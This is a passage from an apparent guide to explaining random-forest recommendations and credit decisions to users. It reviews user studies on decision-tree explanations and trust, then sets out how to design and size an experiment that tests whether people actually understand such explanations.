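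Sufficient reasons can also mislead people. Suppose a forest refuses loans to everyone in one district, and to everyone with both a low income and a short job history. An applicant who fits both descriptions has two sufficient reasons for refusal. The lender truthfully gives only the income and job history as the reason. The applicant finds a better-paid job, keeps it for several years and applies again, and the lender refuses again because of the district.

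This can happen without any intent to deceive. A lender that set its software to prefer familiar features, or features that applicants can change, would get the same reason automatically.

A counterfactual would have exposed the problem, because it has to change at least one condition in every sufficient reason. It would have shown the applicant that to get the loan they needed to leave the district as well as improve their income or job history. When the decision matters, a provider should show a counterfactual alongside the preferred reason, or at least say that other reasons exist. It also helps to set the preferences before looking at individual cases and to let an outsider inspect them. These steps don't seem worth the effort for a film recommendation.

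### Explaining the surprise

Ben's reason reflects a real pattern, and there is no other true reason to offer him, so the remaining option is to explain why this one is surprising. The best test of this approach used single decision trees. It first appeared in *Explaining Decision-Tree Predictions by Addressing Potential Conflicts between Predictions and Plausible Expectations* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2021) and is reported more fully in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023).

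The method looks for a fact about the person that would lead a sensible reader to expect a different outcome. For each feature value $v$ and predicted outcome $C$, it compares $P(C \mid v)$, the share of people with that value who had the outcome, with $P(C)$, the share among everyone, and with the shares for the other outcomes. The prediction conflicts with the value if people with that value are less likely than average to have the predicted outcome and more likely than not to lack it. A conflict also arises when a value seems informative but the decision path never tests it.

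In one example, a decision tree assigns each child applying to a childcare centre a priority place, a place on the waiting list or a rejection. Among children who already have good childcare, 54% go on the waiting list and 11% get priority. Yet a child with good childcare, average health and parents in challenging employment gets priority. The plain explanation lists the conditions on the child's path through the tree. The longer one begins "From the data, one might expect", gives the two percentages, and then adds that among children with average health and parents in challenging employment, those with good childcare are almost certain to get priority.

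The computer produces these texts from templates. It uses earlier research on how people describe differences in probability to choose phrases such as "a great deal more likely".

Maruf and colleagues defined four kinds of conflict. The table's last two columns show how many times participants preferred the longer explanation and how many times they preferred the plain one, excluding those who liked both or neither.

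| What one fact suggests | What the tree did | Childcare | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted outcome is unlikely | Predicted it, using that fact | 33 to 12 | 46 to 21 |
| The predicted outcome is likely | Predicted it, ignoring that fact | 8 to 6 | 14 to 20 |
| A particular other outcome is likely | Predicted something else, using that fact | 33 to 13 | 23 to 6 |
| A particular other outcome is likely | Predicted something else, ignoring that fact | 38 to 14 | 34 to 31 |

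The telecom tree predicted whether customers would leave a phone and internet company. Of the 109 participants, 83 gave valid responses, 41 for childcare and 42 for telecom. They played the director of a childcare centre or a sales representative who had bought an AI system. For each case, they saw the person's features and the relevant percentages, guessed the outcome, and then saw the prediction with both explanations side by side. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation helped them understand the AI's reasoning.

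| Cases | Plain path | Conflict explained |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare, all | 3.02 | 3.61 |
| Childcare, participant had guessed the prediction | 3.20 | 3.61 |
| Childcare, participant had not | 2.66 | 3.61 |
| Telecom, all | 3.33 | 3.49 (not significant) |

Participants rated the longer explanation the same whether or not the prediction surprised them, but surprised participants rated the plain path lower, which widened the gap between the two. In the childcare study, participants were also more willing to act on the prediction after reading the longer explanation (3.56 compared with 3.23). Participants in the telecom study were more willing only when they had not guessed the prediction.

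Length could explain some of this. The longer explanations averaged 60 words and the plain ones 29, and people sometimes prefer longer explanations whatever they contain. Maruf and colleagues reply that length can't be the only cause, because participants didn't favour the longer text for every kind of conflict. That is fair, but a comparison with a 60-word explanation that ignored the conflict would have settled the matter. The ratings also measure how well people felt they understood, which may differ from how well they actually understood.

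When childcare participants had guessed the prediction, they were also more likely to find irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material in the longer version. It would therefore be best to show the longer version only to people who are surprised, but the detection rule doesn't identify them very well. It found at least one potential conflict in 78% of the childcare test cases and in every telecom test case. A service could first ask users what they expect, or show the short explanation with a link to the longer one.

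Another possibility is to let people say what puzzles them. In a second experiment, Maruf and colleagues gave 89 participants a plain explanation of a predicted risk of heart disease, then let them choose from six questions. When the goal was to understand the prediction, the top three questions were what would lead to a different prediction, which factors the system doesn't use, and why it hadn't made the other prediction. Counterfactuals were mostly unpopular with Ramon and colleagues' participants, who had to choose between them and lists of features. Maruf and colleagues' participants already had the reason and wanted a counterfactual in addition to it.

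To answer the "why not" question, the software finds the test on the path that most reduced the chance of the other outcome. Before the tree tested one man's total cholesterol, about 60% of similar men on his path were at low risk. His cholesterol was high, and the chance of a low-risk prediction fell to zero, so the software gave cholesterol as the answer.

### What to tell Ben

None of the four kinds of conflict fits Ben's objection. In the age table, half of baking fans like the documentary, compared with 40% of all viewers, so his taste for baking supports the prediction and appears on his paths. What surprises him is that anyone would consider baking at all. But the same plan still works, which is to state the expectation, give the true reason and then deal with the difference:

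> We recommended this documentary about the deep sea because you like baking shows, though the two may seem unrelated. Among our viewers, 50% of people who like baking shows also like this documentary, compared with 33% of everyone else. That is probably because both are more popular with people over 50.

This explanation is about 55 words long, close to the length of Maruf and colleagues' longer ones. The reason comes from the forest, the percentages from the viewing records, and the last sentence from comparing viewers of similar ages. Without that comparison, a service would have to leave out the last sentence, and Ben might then mistake the correlation for a cause.

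Maruf and colleagues' results don't show whether Ben would be satisfied, because their longer explanations dealt with unexpected outcomes and with ignored facts. He may also dislike learning that his viewing habits indicate something about his age, but he would at least have an honest answer to his question.

The viewer who likes all three kinds of programme needs a different addition, showing that the recommendation doesn't depend on baking. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes pairing an explanation with a second one that prevents a likely misreading. Here the second could be "You would have got the same recommendation without baking shows, because you also like space films and nature series."

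### Stories from language models

A language model can turn a list of feature contributions into fluent prose without templates, and users can ask it follow-up questions. But it may also invent an explanation for why a feature contributed. Ben's split-by-split contributions are +0.25 for baking shows and −0.17 for nature series. Given these numbers, a language model might write that his love of baking shows reveals a patient curiosity about how things are made, and that the deep sea rewards this curiosity.

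Ben might well like that story, but neither the forest nor the two numbers contain anything about patience or curiosity. The language model would be supplying a cause for what is only an association, as the judge did on hearing about District N. Asking Ben whether he finds the story convincing would not reveal that the cause was invented, because his answer would measure only how plausible the story is.

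Software can easily check part of such a story by comparing the features it mentions, the direction of their effects and their order of importance with the contributions. Nothing in the forest corresponds to a claim about *why* a feature matters, so that claim needs separate evidence. The service can give the language model this evidence, such as the comparison by age, and instruct it to use nothing else. The service should still check the result, because the model may not follow the instruction. For a single short explanation like Ben's, a template is enough and is less likely to introduce errors.

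### When the law requires the strange reason

A streaming service can decide how much to tell Ben, but a US lender that refuses someone credit has less choice. The official interpretation of Regulation B, the federal rule on equal access to credit, requires the lender to disclose the actual reasons for the refusal, even if the applicant may not see what they have to do with creditworthiness. It gives the age of a car as an example of such a reason. It also forbids leaving out a factor that was a principal reason for the decision.

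If a lender's forest refused someone because their car was old, the lender can't give "insufficient income" as the reason just because it sounds more sensible. Nor can it use a list of preferred features to leave out the car's age if that was a principal reason. The interpretation doesn't require the lender to describe how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can comply and still leave the applicant as puzzled as Ben. The lender may add an explanation of the link if it has evidence for one, but the car's age has to stay in the notice.

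## Testing what people understand when they see the paths

Even a true and carefully worded reason can mislead people about how a forest works, and researchers seldom check for this. Of the 59 papers on interpreting random forests that Haddouchi and Berrado reviewed, only eight reported experiments with users. Seven of these had 10 to 46 participants, and the eighth was larger but used other kinds of model.

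### Showing people the trees

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) showed people paths from the decision trees that had chosen music for them. The recommender first found artists popular with listeners of similar taste. It then picked songs by features such as tempo, loudness and danceability, using 100 trees trained separately for each participant. The trees were built by *bagging*, which works like a random forest without feature subsampling.

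The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs each. A researcher gave them explanations on paper and, after each song, asked why they thought the system had chosen it.

The explanations differed in two ways. *Soundness* is how accurately each part of an explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"). *Completeness* is how much of the system the explanation describes ("the whole truth"). "Because you like baking shows" is a sound but incomplete explanation of Ben's recommendation, because it leaves out Tree 2's opposing vote.

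| Group | Explanation of the song | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Four of the 100 trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, an overview of the whole process |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's certainty |
| Sound but incomplete | Four of the 100 trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Complete but unsound | A tree with a single test that imitated the 100 | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, an overview of the whole process |

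Every group also got a full list of the song features the system used. The sheet for Nirvana's "Breed" began with the vote, in which the computer had predicted "93 of the 100 times" that the participant would like the song. It then listed four of those predictions, each with the features its tree had tested and the range of values the tree required.

To measure understanding, the researchers counted each participant's correct statements about the system, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Attributing a song to a single path through one tree counted as a mistake.

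In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, three of the four highest scores came from the group given the fullest explanations, while most people given medium ones scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. People who saw the same kind of four-tree sheet without the overview scored among the worst, and one of them said she was still trying to "grasp and understand this whole thing". Seeing the true paths may not help people much if they don't know how the system combines them.

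The single-test summaries received the three lowest trust ratings. One participant couldn't understand why only loudness kept coming up. Yet the group that saw these summaries was also the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort.

At some point, every participant assumed the system had information it didn't, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they had the full list of features. Participants seem to have paid little attention to the vote count, since only two mentioned how certain the system was, each of them once.

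The comparison between groups is weak evidence because each group had only four or five people. If the explanations had made no difference, one of the four groups would still have taken at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time. The scoring also favoured people who had received more facts to repeat, and no group went without explanations.

The evidence is stronger for the mistake that all 17 people made. We can be 95% confident that at least 84% of similar people would make it too. A streaming service should therefore expect Ben to assume that it has information it lacks, such as what the documentary is about. Giving him a list of the features it uses may not correct this.

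### Following a tree and liking it

Some people find even a tiny decision tree hard to read. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed 32 people without technical knowledge of AI a set of cards, each with a different form of explanation. The cards covered tasks such as pricing a house, estimating the risk of diabetes and identifying a bird. One card had a tree with only two features and two layers, and several people struggled with it. "It's confusing," one said. Another called the tree "the most logical one" but wouldn't have used it to explain a house price to family.

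Many participants looked for the branch that applied to their own case and ignored the rest. This supports showing people only their own decision path, or at least highlighting it within the whole tree.

Everyone understood a bar chart of feature scores at once, but some read it as a list of causes. One participant saw that body weight ranked above exercise as a factor in diabetes risk and decided to change their diet instead of going to the gym, a choice the chart didn't support. Jin and colleagues were collecting opinions to help designers, and the cards contained placeholder content instead of a real model's output, so the study can't show which form of explanation people would have used correctly.

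Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues measured both opinions and understanding in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2022). They showed 231 people videos of a simulated car on a highway and asked them to predict what it would do next. Participants answered four questions without an explanation and four with one. The explanation was the decision tree that controlled the car, a prose description of the tree, a simplified and indented version of that description, or program code.

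In the study, people shown the tree answered an estimated 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people shown the simplified text. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful, so a company that relied on user ratings would have chosen the explanation that taught people less.

Participants with little experience of computing, though, made better predictions with the simplified text than with the tree. Bastani and colleagues found that students could follow a 31-node tree, but those students were trained in machine learning, so the finding may not apply to a streaming service's customers.

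It also matters whether people can still see the tree when they need it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people a small decision tree, a list of feature weights, or a mixture of the two. The explanations approximated a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms. Participants predicted the network's answers, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory.

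| Correct predictions in the decision-tree group | Tree in view | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |

The trees matched the network's answer in 90% of cases, so people who followed them perfectly would have scored 90%. Participants made a fair number of mistakes even while looking at a tree of two or three layers. With the weights, their results did not differ significantly between the two conditions, which suggests that people found the weights easier to remember. On the wine data, people who had seen weights were also better at changing one feature to flip the network's answer, succeeding 43.6% of the time compared with 26.8% for people who had seen the tree.

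These figures probably make both kinds of explanation look better than they are, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people, almost half of everyone who took part, for failing a simple comprehension check.

### Trusting the wrong predictions

Even people who understand an explanation may rely on the model when they shouldn't. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had people label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label them again after seeing a computer's answers. The computer was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It highlighted either the four words that had most influenced its answer, four random words, or nothing. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave valid responses.

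The table covers the two better classifiers. Its last column shows how often people switched to the computer's label when their own was correct and the computer's was wrong.

| Computer's accuracy | Highlighted words | Self-reported trust | Gave up a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 12% |
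| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |

Accuracy affected self-reported trust more than the explanations did. Trust in the classifier with 3% accuracy was about 2 whatever the computer highlighted, even when the explanation was true.

The top three rows are more worrying. People who saw no explanation reported the most trust in the 97% classifier but were the least likely to follow it when it was wrong. People who saw the faithful explanation were the most likely to do so. The evidence is thin, because a classifier that good makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, and each condition had only around 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous and want further research to validate it. If the result holds, a faithful explanation can make people worse at catching mistakes, and a trust questionnaire would not detect the problem.

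Professionals can be just as uncritical. For *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018), Collaris, Vink and van Wijk built two screens of explanations for Achmea, a Dutch insurer looking for fraud in sick-leave policies. Achmea's model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each and was trained on about 40,000 policies, only 129 of which were labeled as fraud. One screen showed split-by-split feature contributions and charts of how the prediction would change if one feature changed. The other showed short rules taken from the decision paths.

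Five fraud experts liked the screens, especially the one with rules, and expected them to speed up their work. But the three methods disagreed about which features mattered, and neither the experts nor the insurer's data scientists questioned this, even when Collaris and colleagues tried to provoke them into it. The experts also treated the explanations as causal. The study therefore shows that approval from experienced staff is poor evidence that an explanation is right. It had only five experts and didn't count the frauds they caught, so it can't show whether the screens improved their decisions.

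In the most relevant recent trial, *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest to predict Dutch house prices from ten features and tested it on 236 people. One group saw only the forest's predictions. The others also saw feature scores, a *point counterfactual* or an *interval counterfactual*. Both kinds of counterfactual describe changes to the house that would have lowered its predicted price by €50,000. A point counterfactual gives exact values, such as a living area of 95 square metres instead of 120, while an interval counterfactual gives ranges, such as 90 to 100 square metres.

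When participants could see the prediction and explanation, only the interval group estimated the real prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The point group also did somewhat better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior, but their results don't support such a strong conclusion. The estimated improvements were 0.164 for intervals and 0.123 for points on the study's standardized scale, and they found no significant difference between the types of explanation.

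In the next part, participants had to predict the forest's answer without first seeing its prediction or an explanation. None of the explanations helped. The interval group may therefore have learned to use a prediction better when they saw one, without learning how the forest worked. The interval group also chose to rely on the forest more often in the final part, unless some of the house's features were hidden. Röber and colleagues didn't vary the forest's accuracy, so they can't say whether the extra reliance was justified.

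### What to measure

Together, these studies give strong reasons to test several things separately. A good starting point is the list in *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Tom Dietterich (2016). A good explanation might satisfy users, lead them to act appropriately, teach them when to trust the system, or let them predict what it will do. Dietterich put two question marks after satisfaction. He also recalls that buyers of expert systems in the 1980s insisted on an explanation feature, but nobody used it.

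The streaming service could turn this list into a test with three groups, who all see the same invented viewers and the forest's predictions for them. One group gets no reasons, another gets true reasons, and the third gets false ones. Inventing the viewers means nobody receives a false explanation of their own recommendations. At the end, the service should tell everyone which reasons were false.

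The false reasons should be as short and plausible as the true ones, so that only their truth differs. Papenmeier and colleagues used random words, which often looked like nonsense, and they suggest testing explanations that make sense but aren't faithful. For example, a viewer might like baking shows and nature series but not space films. The true reason for her "yes" is that she likes baking shows. "Because she likes nature series" sounds better but is false, since a viewer who likes only nature series gets a "no".

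The service also has to check that its false reasons are uninformative. When Papenmeier and colleagues gave their best classifier only the four random words from each text, it still gave its original answer 74% of the time. In Ben's forest, the rule "yes if the viewer likes nature series" predicts correctly for five of the eight possible viewers. This false reason is uninformative because always answering "yes" does equally well.

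#### Predicting the forest's output

After the examples, participants predict the forest's answers for 20 new viewers without seeing any more reasons. The choice of viewers matters. Someone who reads "because you like baking shows" may conclude that *only* baking fans get the recommendation. That is Tree 3's rule, which is wrong only for Ana.

The test should therefore include plenty of viewers like Ana. If it has five baking fans, five viewers like Ana and ten who get a "no", a person with the false belief scores 15 out of 20 but gets every viewer like Ana wrong. An overall score of 75% would look respectable, so the service should report the results for each kind of viewer. In a larger forest, a solver could find viewers who expose this kind of misreading.

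Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to measure how much harm errors in an explanation do. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by whether one section contained a peak or a valley. The rest of each curve had similar bumps, so people needed a highlight to find the right section. Each participant practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

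| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so an explanation that was 70% correct was almost useless. Even the perfect highlights helped only some people, and others scored close to chance. Participants also had to describe the pattern in words, and only 14 of the 51 who saw perfect highlights described it correctly. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern. The streaming service should ask for a description too, since it may reveal a mistake that the test with 20 new viewers missed.

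#### Spotting planted reasons

For this task, the service deliberately trains a copy of the forest to learn some bad patterns. It edits the training data so that a few unrelated titles match the outcome, retrains the copy, and confirms that the patterns fail on new viewers. Participants then see a mix of good and bad reasons and mark the ones the service shouldn't rely on.

If all the planted reasons were strange and all the genuine ones sensible, people could do well by rejecting whatever sounded odd. A fairer set would have 20 reasons, five of each kind:

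| | Sounds sensible | Sounds odd |
|---|---|---|
| Real pattern | 5 | 5, such as baking shows |
| Planted coincidence | 5 | 5 |

Someone who rejects every reason that seems odd will catch half of the planted reasons and wrongly reject half of the real ones, which is no better than guessing. To do better, participants need evidence, such as how often each pattern held among new viewers. The group without explanations sees no reasons to evaluate, so this task is best for comparing versions of an explanation, such as one with that evidence and one without it.

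Bad patterns also turn up without anyone planting them. At the insurer, the software had filled in some missing values with numbers such as 9999. One resulting condition for fraud was that the person had been ill for less than 50 years, which only separated real entries from filled-in ones. A test could include a few conditions like this to see whether staff notice.

#### Deciding when to overrule

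Participants next learn a fact that the forest didn't have and decide whether to keep its recommendation. Suppose the fact is that a flatmate watched all the baking shows on the viewer's account. Participants should overrule the forest if the viewer is Ben, because all three trees vote "no" without baking. They should keep the recommendation for the viewer who likes all three kinds of programme, because two of the three trees still vote "yes" based on the taste for space films and nature series.

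Only someone who knows what each recommendation depended on can get both cases right. Always keeping or always overruling the recommendation gets just one right. The service can check the answers by rerunning the forest with the corrected record. It should count wrongly kept and wrongly overruled recommendations separately, because Papenmeier and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation could reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

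A hospital could use the same design to test whether doctors understand the asthma rule. It would tell them that it plans to treat the patient at home. Doctors who understood why the predicted risk was low would then refuse to rely on the prediction.

#### Recording satisfaction separately

At the end, participants rate how well they understood the forest and how much they liked the explanations. These ratings are useful because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, but the service shouldn't average them with the other scores. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were completely correct. A high rating is therefore not evidence of accuracy when an explanation is wrong, which is when a warning is most needed.

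Here is how the service might read some possible results:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| People with true reasons predict better than both other groups | The content of the reasons taught them something |
| True and false reasons help equally | Having any explanation made people pay more attention |
| People like the true reasons but predict no better than those without any | The reasons are pleasant to read but don't explain the forest |
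| People with true reasons keep more bad recommendations | The reasons are causing overconfidence |

Participants should resemble the service's real users. The service should also record their experience with computing, because Tambwekar and colleagues found that this experience can reverse the result. It should repeat a few prediction questions while participants can see the reasons, to distinguish people who can't follow a reason from those who have forgotten it.

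### How many people to test

The service should choose one main measure in advance. Here it is the share of the 20 new viewers that each participant predicts correctly. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the smallest difference worth detecting is $\delta$, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

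$z_\alpha$ depends on how much risk of a false alarm the service accepts, and $z_\beta$ depends on how sure it wants to be of detecting a real difference. The plan is to compare true reasons with no reasons and with false ones. Splitting the usual 5% risk of a false alarm between these two comparisons gives $z_\alpha = 2.24$, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference gives $z_\beta = 0.84$.

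The standard deviation is the hardest number to guess when choosing a sample size. Baer and colleagues assumed 17.3 percentage points and recruited about 50 people per group. But among people who saw perfect highlights, the standard deviation was 23.7 points, because some worked out the pattern and others never did. As a result, the comparison between perfect and 85% correct highlights was inconclusive, even though the scores differed by 6.6 points.

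The table shows how many people each group needs.

| Standard deviation | To detect 10 points (2 of 20 viewers) | To detect 5 points (1 of 20 viewers) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 55 | 220 |
| 24 points | 110 | 438 |

Planning for 24 points and a difference of two viewers would be sensible, and requires 110 people per group, or 330 in all. If one response in eight is unusable, as in Papenmeier and colleagues' study, the service would need to recruit 378. With four people per group, about as many as Kulesza and colleagues had, the smallest detectable difference under the same formula is 52 points, more than the gap between guessing and a perfect score.

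This test need not cost much, although Dietterich notes that studies with people are expensive and asks whether cheaper substitutes exist. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3 for a study that took about 12 minutes. At £3 each, 378 people would cost £1,134 before the recruitment platform's fees, but a test with all these tasks would take longer, so participants should get more. Doctors or fraud experts would cost far more and be much harder to recruit in such numbers. A hospital or insurer could refine the test on cheaper participants first, but it would still have to run the overruling task with its own staff, because the explanations will affect their decisions.
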